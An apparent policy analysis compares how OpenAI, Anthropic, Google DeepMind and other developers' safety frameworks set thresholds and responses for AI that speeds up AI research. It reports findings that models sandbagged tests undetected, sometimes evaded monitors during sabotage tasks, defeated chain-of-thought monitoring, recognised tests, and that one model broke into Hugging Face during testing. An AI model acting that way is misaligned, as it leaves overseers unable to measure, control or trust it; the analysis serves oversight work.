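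None of these tiers mentions AI research or the pace of progress. A model that produced a new generation every four weeks would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework after several months. But if it couldn't hide what it was doing, it wouldn't fit Tier 2 or Tier 3, because both include the ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". This is puzzling, because no tier describes self-improvement. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI still relies on the thresholds from 2025.

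The tiers do cover the related danger that a research model could hide sabotage from its overseers. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. This resembles part of Tier 2, but succeeding sometimes is well short of succeeding reliably, as Tier 2 requires, and OpenAI was deliberately pushing the model to evade its monitors.

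The newer framework also covers internal use more narrowly. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI would halt both if the risk were unacceptable, but the framework has no explicit halt clause. This could matter legally, because OpenAI names this document as its framework under the California law, while the halt clause for self-improvement is in the older one.

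The newer document is stricter in other respects. It covers risks that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI must also assess the document at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

### How recent models scored

OpenAI reported that Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High self-improvement. The test used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six of the tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%). GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, scored lower, so it is also below the threshold. GPT-5.5's launch results are a poor comparison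 because it came out before OpenAI introduced these tests.

Four other tests cover different parts of AI research:

- KernelGen 1P: the model writes and speeds up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT: it has one high-end chip and tries to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best human solution so far cuts the time by about 72%.
- PostTrainBench Lite: it has five hours and one chip to improve a small open model on a benchmark.
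- MLE-Bench Revised: it attempts 72 problems from machine-learning competitions.

OpenAI replaced its earlier tests partly because models were close to the maximum score on one of them and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. The new tests are more realistic, but they still measure only parts of engineering work. OpenAI acknowledges that success at NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a full-scale training run.

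None of the five benchmarks measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done, which is what High is about. A model could fail nine of the 41 debugging tasks and still help everyone on the staff as much as an extra engineer would. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in the same month it reported Astra's score, and the definition of High is too vague to show how far an intern is from a mid-career engineer. A survey of completed projects, with a comparison group working without the model, would be better evidence than another benchmark.

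The scores could also be too low. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound. Astra can also deliberately underperform without being detected, though there's no sign that it did so on these tests. For such cases, OpenAI lists the remedy of using a test method that overcomes the underperformance or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

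OpenAI names no outside evaluator for Astra's self-improvement assessment. For Astra's other assessments, it brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tests offensive cyber skills. Version 2 of the framework provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their initial work is on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Their findings may show whether a model would sabotage research, but that is a different question from how much the model speeds research up.

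In version 2, OpenAI also promises public results only for "major deployments", so it does not have to publish a self-improvement score for GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it has held back. This is a serious limitation because the risk from self-improvement arises inside the company.

### The rewrite

OpenAI says it is rewriting the framework because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The separate category for self-improvement is newer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two recent developments: Astra appeared to be approaching Critical in cyber, and an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Neither involved self-improvement, so there is no particular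 reason to expect new thresholds for it.

The break-in is still relevant. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged to reporters. A developer could make the same mistake under any framework that adds safeguards only after a model is found to be highly capable. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and uses about 20% extra computing power.

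OpenAI has changed its practices faster than it has updated its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify this.

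By 18 November, OpenAI had described a three-stage process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions.

Reviewing a model before employees use it improves the framework's coverage of a fast transition, because that is when the model could start to speed up OpenAI's research. But the reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, so a well-contained, well-behaved model could pass and still speed up research enough that the next generation arrives in four weeks.

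On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. The thresholds are based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI published its own models' scores over time. These data could make the lagging indicator much easier to apply. OpenAI would need to state how large a fall in perplexity counts as a generation and how long such a fall took in 2024, then report the current figure for its internal models every month.

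## What does Anthropic's framework say about AI that speeds up AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's lagging indicator. The threshold is also met if Anthropic only expects a doubling. On 10 November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. Its framework therefore shows what a developer has to do after crossing such a threshold.

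The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the newest version.

### The threshold

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because current models are probably strongest there and it finds that field easier to assess. Anthropic warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly". This is the main danger of a fast transition, so the framework mentions the risk and passes the first test.

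Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Replacement: its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

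The second case, acceleration, applies only if progress is twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Acceleration is the case that matters for now, because replacement still looks some way off. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached full autonomy in none of the areas of AI research that Anthropic measured in August.

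### What has to double

In version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged on its policy page that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

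An example in the policy shows the difference between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. Now suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, and algorithms improve 9-fold in the year as a result. Computing power still grows only 3-fold, because it depends on money and factories. The total gain is 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

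If Anthropic's threshold measured productivity, the company would probably have crossed it by the time its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive.

Anthropic has since dropped the reference to 2018–2024 as well, which could make the threshold harder to meet. If progress sped up in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and stayed fast for three generations of models, it would now have to double from that faster pace to meet the threshold.

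Under the July revision, Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met if AI only kept research progress steady, because a steady pace may just continue. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress would fall by half without AI, but AI's help kept it steady. Research would then be going twice as fast as it would without AI, but the threshold still wouldn't be met. That seems right for a threshold about a fast transition, since AI would only be offsetting diminishing returns. Anthropic would still depend on models that might sabotage its research, but it has a separate threshold for that danger. It wants this threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

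### From version 2 to version 3

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and split it into two levels the following March. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

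If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold far above entry-level research.

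Anthropic hadn't used its uncertainty to justify doing less, though the timing of the change looks convenient. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 along with the determination. The bigger drawback of the change is that it removes an early warning, because a model will probably be able to replace junior researchers before it can double the pace of the whole company. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but it hasn't added any yet.

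When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new structure. First, thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND, a research institute, says its highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

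The point about security applies best to defending against the most capable states. Anthropic doesn't need a government's help to keep records of what its research agents do or to limit their access, so it could make firm commitments on both.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is cautiously favourable towards the new version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the extra transparency, though Anthropic still largely reports on itself, and it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI thinks that whether the new version is an improvement depends on how Anthropic implements it and how those developers react.

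### What follows from crossing it

Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. For automated AI research, the two lists compare as follows:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
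| Theft and misuse | Complete ambitious security research projects, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined | Make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models | Make a strong argument that malicious employees with the fullest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, with controls that bind even the chief executive |
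| Misaligned models | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings and by testing whether the audits themselves can be fooled | Make a strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence |

These are sensible precautions for a company whose models do much of its research. The logs would cover internal work and could expose a model tampering with its successor. The recommendation to suspect the evidence is also good, because by this stage AI might be producing much of the analysis people use to judge its safety.

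But neither list includes anything that would slow the research down. Although Anthropic names speed as the danger, its measures are against theft, misuse, insiders and misalignment. A developer could follow every recommendation in the table and still produce new models faster than governments or its own safety staff could adapt to them.

Crossing the threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Version 3.0 dropped its earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and an appendix now requires delays only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is much higher, so Anthropic should recognise an acceleration sooner, but OpenAI has promised to halt development when it reaches its threshold.

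The framework therefore does poorly on the third test, whether it specifies a response. Anthropic has gone further outside the policy. For instance, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. It is also considering changes to the policy that would keep people in control of developing frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, so a rule against doing so would be an obvious addition.

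### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe each threat, the evidence about Anthropic's models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether Anthropic has crossed any thresholds and explain why the benefits justify the risks.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and make the final decisions about development and deployment. They normally only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help hold it to its mission. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar dangers.

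A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, but only some internal ones. Anthropic must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. If it finds such an increase between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules may not cover the way AI currently speeds up research. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR they mostly use models as assistants. An assistant could double the pace of research without doing any of it autonomously, and Anthropic would then have to report on it only if it judged the extra risk significant.

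The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and promises to grade its own progress, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) that at least matched the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. The work focused on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bug bounties.

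That goal is also part of the plan for automated research in the table above. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects too. Starting early was wise because such work takes time, but it meant that much of Anthropic's response to the threshold was already under way or complete when the company crossed it in November.

### Outside review

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. They receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their view of what the company has removed from the public version.

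However, a full review is compulsory only if the report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request one. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This definition works for replacement, which depends on what a model can do, but works badly for acceleration, because the pace of progress describes a company rather than any one model. Anthropic says it has met the threshold, but it has also said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, hasn't, so it's unclear whether Anthropic has any highly capable models or whether the rule on reviews now applies.

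In practice, METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both of the year's Risk Reports. Its review of the August report appeared nearly twelve weeks after the report did, as part of the longer investigation at Anthropic. Twelve weeks would be a long delay if the company's research had doubled in pace.

### How Anthropic has applied the threshold

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR argued that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

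*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report, says that Anthropic rated the risk as low but with less conviction than before. Its models had saturated its best task-based tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

Anthropic's August estimate was that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI was a key reason the faster trends had continued.

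METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

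Anthropic didn't claim a doubling in the system cards that followed, either. The estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 that Mowshowitz cites come from the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. METR published its higher estimate in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

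Anthropic's threshold has a problem with the second test, which is whether it can be measured, because even researchers who had seen the private data couldn't settle whether the company had crossed it. METR's confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which benchmarks to use, how to combine them or how certain the company must be that the true figure exceeds 2.

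Anthropic's position changed in about two weeks, as Zinner shows by comparing three versions of its documents for investors. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had described that model as not meeting the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

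Counting expected progress is a strength of this framework, because an indicator based only on past progress would respond late. But "expect" is the vaguest word in the threshold, because the policy doesn't say how far ahead Anthropic should look. The same wording was in force in August. If the private figures already implied 1.97 then, a forecast of even slightly faster progress would have met the threshold. Perhaps Anthropic's forecasts changed over the next three months, or perhaps it began to interpret the word differently. Outsiders can't tell, because the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing the forecasts, among other material.

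The framework therefore fails the second test, although it comes closer than most of OpenAI's thresholds because it defines a doubling and a baseline. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by choosing one index, such as its own version of the Epoch index, and publishing the baseline in points per year. If the baseline were 12 points a year, Anthropic could treat the threshold as met whenever its central forecast for the next six months exceeded 12 points. People could still disagree about how much of the gain came from AI, but they would all be using the same measure of progress.

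## What do Google DeepMind and the other developers say?

Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that automates it. Neither includes a number, so both are harder to apply than Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. But once a model reaches either threshold, Google must approve a written safety argument before its staff use the model to automate research, which is a better rule for internal use than OpenAI's at its High level. At the end of 2025, most other developers had weaker rules than these three, and some left out the risk.

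The newest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported changes to the framework as news in September, but they match the April text.

### Google's thresholds for AI research

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if Google added no safeguards. Two of them concern machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), Google's term for AI research:

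- ML R&D acceleration level 1: the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and the result is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- ML R&D automation level 1: the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, and the total cost is roughly the same as the team's.

Reviewers could easily disagree about what "substantially" means. Suppose Google's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 15. One reviewer might call that substantial, while another might wait for a doubling. They could also disagree about the baseline, because Google doesn't specify which years count as historical.

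The acceleration level is also a lagging indicator, because a model reaches it only after someone has used the model and progress has sped up. Anthropic, by contrast, counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that has already happened.

In Google's automation level, "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model that could replace the team that writes low-level code for chips, but not the team that designs new models, would meet only the first definition. Google probably means every team, since it recommends much stricter security at this level. If so, the automation level is close to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

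Google's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. A model that cost three times as much as the researchers it replaced could meet Anthropic's test for replacement, which allows up to five times the cost, but probably not Google's. Yet a company racing its competitors might be willing to pay that much for research that took a tenth of the time.

Google's approach to gathering evidence is sensible, though. For most dangers, a developer has to assume that others might try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge these levels partly by how much its models have sped up its own work. Such a speedup is more direct evidence than a benchmark such as OpenAI's 41 debugging tasks.

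### What Google is trying to prevent

Google comes close to describing a fast transition. It warns that anyone with unrestricted access to a model at the automation level, and enough computing power, could reach far more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time", and that AI systems might do so too. Google thinks this could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence against "rapidly improving and potentially superhuman AI systems" used by people who mean harm. At the acceleration level, it is concerned that a stolen model could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI.

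These warnings are mostly about theft, but Google would have the same model and more chips than almost any thief. Google would presumably use the model more responsibly, but society would have no more time to adapt to rapid progress at Google than to rapid progress by a thief. Google partly acknowledges this elsewhere in the framework, warning that AI research capabilities could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks if developers don't handle them properly. The framework therefore passes the first test, naming the risk, but fails the second because neither threshold is measurable.

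Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale that broadly follows RAND's:

| Threshold | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Level 3, which may include controls that stop any one person from getting access alone | Much of the speed-up will come from systems and workflows built around the model, so stealing the weights alone is less useful |
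| Automation | Level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and better protecting data centres | A thief could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities, so the security is worth a substantial cost to innovation |

Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendation would probably also require Level 4. Google says the whole industry must adopt that level, because one company's security does little good if a thief can steal a similar model from another.

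Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if its protections match those on other models with similar capabilities. If three companies each had a model that could automate research, and all three had only level 2 security, each could cite the other two to justify this. Google could also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This is hard to justify for a model that can automate AI research, because nobody can take back the weights afterwards.

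### Review before internal use

Google's deployment rules for these models cover external releases and "high-risk" internal uses. Google gives automating AI research as an example of a high-risk internal use.

Google first develops safeguards, such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training, and tests whether people or the model itself could get around them. It then makes a safety case for accepting the remaining risk. Finally, an internal body must approve the case before deployment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments because those can also pose a risk when a model is highly capable at AI research.

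A model can't reach the acceleration level until Google has used it to speed up research, so the review would be required only after the use it is supposed to assess. Google could avoid this by requiring a review whenever it expects a model to accelerate research substantially.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels as an early warning. When a model crosses one, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to change the alert threshold.

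Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment and runs lighter checks on later versions after each round of post-training. In 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 of its framework sets no fixed schedule, although Google may test more often if progress is using up its safety margin.

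Another gap is that the deployment review doesn't apply to "further development". Google could keep training a more capable successor while deciding whether employees may use the current model. Development still has to meet the security conditions, so inadequate security could in principle stop it, but an inadequate plan for controlling the model could not.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity, points out that Google doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also criticises Google for not committing to outside review under defined conditions, as Anthropic has. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google only "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities.

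The third test is whether the framework specifies a response. Google does better than Anthropic on internal use but worse than OpenAI on halting development.

### Why version 3.1 combines AI research with misalignment

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, made misalignment a separate, exploratory category. Its misalignment levels were only illustrative, and it had no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk from misalignment was acceptable. Version 3.1 combines misalignment with AI research in a single category and adds such criteria.

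There are good reasons to treat the two categories together. Flynn and colleagues argue that a model capable enough to accelerate AI research might also take actions nobody asked for, and that developers would probably use such models to develop and deploy AI. For example, a misaligned model that writes training code could introduce a flaw that makes its successor harder to control. The GovAI reviewer suggests that Google combined the categories because the threats are similar and call for similar safeguards.

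But like Anthropic's plans, Google's listed safeguards for this category don't include a limit on the pace of research, although Google could achieve something similar by restricting what models may do.

Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. The level for stealth and situational awareness covers a model's ability to discover useful details about where it is running and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level if Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, these abilities could let the model significantly undermine human control.

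The wording is vague, as the GovAI reviewer complains, and Google doesn't specify which tests it would use. But "cannot rule out" has the advantage that Google has to act even when it is unsure what a model can do. It must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

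This gives Google a reason to monitor a research model well before it can replace a research team. But it doesn't replace an earlier threshold on speed, because a model's stealth doesn't reliably indicate how much it can accelerate research.

### How Google assessed Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists AI research as one of four main risk areas and misalignment as still exploratory.

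Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers the company's newest flagship, added an assessment of how far Google had automated its own AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but AI was starting to automate some components of the work, with people still involved.

The first finding suggests that Argon hasn't reached the acceleration level, and the second suggests that it hasn't reached the automation level. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching three other levels without safeguards: the critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the tracked level for stealth.

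Google's finding came about a month before Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold of a doubling. The difference may be because Google's models are less useful to researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Argon is a substantial advance for Google but still prefers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alternatively, the companies may measure acceleration differently. If both reported their progress on the same index, outsiders could distinguish between these explanations.

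The stealth result is more worrying. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This limitation offers some reassurance because AI research involves many hard tasks, but a model might need only an easy task to sabotage a project. Argon is also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it would behave during real work.

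Google has built a platform for monitoring its agents, with a team that responds to alerts. It also avoids training models directly against these monitors, because doing so could teach the models to hide their reasoning. These precautions are useful against a misaligned research model, whether or not the model speeds up research.

The report has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none in its assessment of AI research risks. Google's conclusion about its own acceleration therefore seems to rest mainly on its own judgement. Mowshowitz says such holistic assessments can work at a company with a strong safety culture, but fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe.

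### Microsoft, Amazon and Magic

METR's December 2025 survey is a broader comparison, but it predates Google's current framework and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Other companies may also have revised their documents since then.

Only six of the twelve companies included automated AI research in their frameworks: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Even so, it is among the dangers that frameworks most often cover.

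Microsoft included AI research in a broader category called advanced autonomy and rated each capability as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's reason for separating self-improvement from a similar category applies to Microsoft too. A model that needs constant supervision isn't very autonomous, but it could still double the pace of research if it helped every researcher enough. Microsoft's thresholds were also qualitative, so they fail the second test. METR did find that Microsoft's framework included conditions for halting both release and development.

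Amazon's framework had a critical threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed it, the development team would apply "appropriate safeguards", which on its own is too vague to count as a response. By METR's count, Amazon's was the only one of the six frameworks covering AI research that had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

Magic's framework covered both AI research and models that copy themselves and operate independently. Its capability levels were only illustrative, but Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. METR singles out Magic and xAI for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

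### xAI, Meta and the others

xAI had a category for loss of control but none for AI research. It also described its numerical thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which is weaker than a promise to use them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, but none for halting development. Naver, a South Korean technology company, also covered loss of control without AI research, and METR doesn't count its framework among those with capability thresholds.

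These categories could still cover a research model that evaded its overseers, but not necessarily one that followed instructions and developed its successors too quickly, so neither framework passes the first test.

Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario, such as a small group with limited skills completing complex laboratory work. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company couldn't reduce the risk.

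A possible defence of this approach is that it doesn't matter how a dangerous model came about. If an AI system doing research at Meta designed a successor that could help build a biological weapon, Meta's tests should detect that ability. This works as long as Meta can test each new model and build safeguards before the next one arrives. A fast transition could leave too little time for that, and Meta had no threshold for detecting that research was speeding up. The framework also offered no protection against a successor that was dangerous because people couldn't control it.

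The Emirati AI company G42, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA covered neither AI research nor loss of control as a main category. Cohere focused on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA did consider a model's level of autonomy when deciding which risks applied.

### Developers without a framework on the list

METR counted twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, so at least eight signatories hadn't published a framework by December 2025. The signatories missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks include Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

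METR's list includes no Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. These companies may still have internal safety policies, or public documents that METR didn't count, but METR's comparison provides no evidence that any Chinese developer has a threshold for AI research or loss of control.

These gaps also weaken the existing frameworks. Google says its security recommendations will have limited value unless the whole industry follows them, and it may consider a rival's weaker safeguards when deciding how much security is enough. A company with no threshold for AI research could therefore make it easier for Google to relax its protections.

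The table shows whether each framework names the risk of AI-driven acceleration, sets a measurable threshold for it and specifies a response. "December 2025" is the date of METR's survey, and the frameworks may be older.

| Developer | Document and date | Risk named? | Measurable threshold? | Response specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Yes | Nearly, for a fivefold speed-up, but not for its other thresholds | Halt at Critical, but only security at High |
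| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Yes | No, although it specifies a doubling | Weak: safeguards and reports, but no general duty to halt |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes | No | Partly: security and a review of internal use, but no such review of further development |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, December 2025 | Yes, within advanced autonomy | No | Partly: conditions for halting release and development |
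| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, December 2025 | Yes | Has a threshold, probably qualitative | Weak: "appropriate safeguards" and conditions for halting deployment |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, December 2025 | Yes | No, only illustrative levels | Partly: conditions for halting development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, December 2025 | No, only loss of control | None for AI research | None for AI research |
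| Naver | AI Safety Framework, December 2025 | No, only loss of control | No | None for AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 | No | None for AI research | None for AI research |
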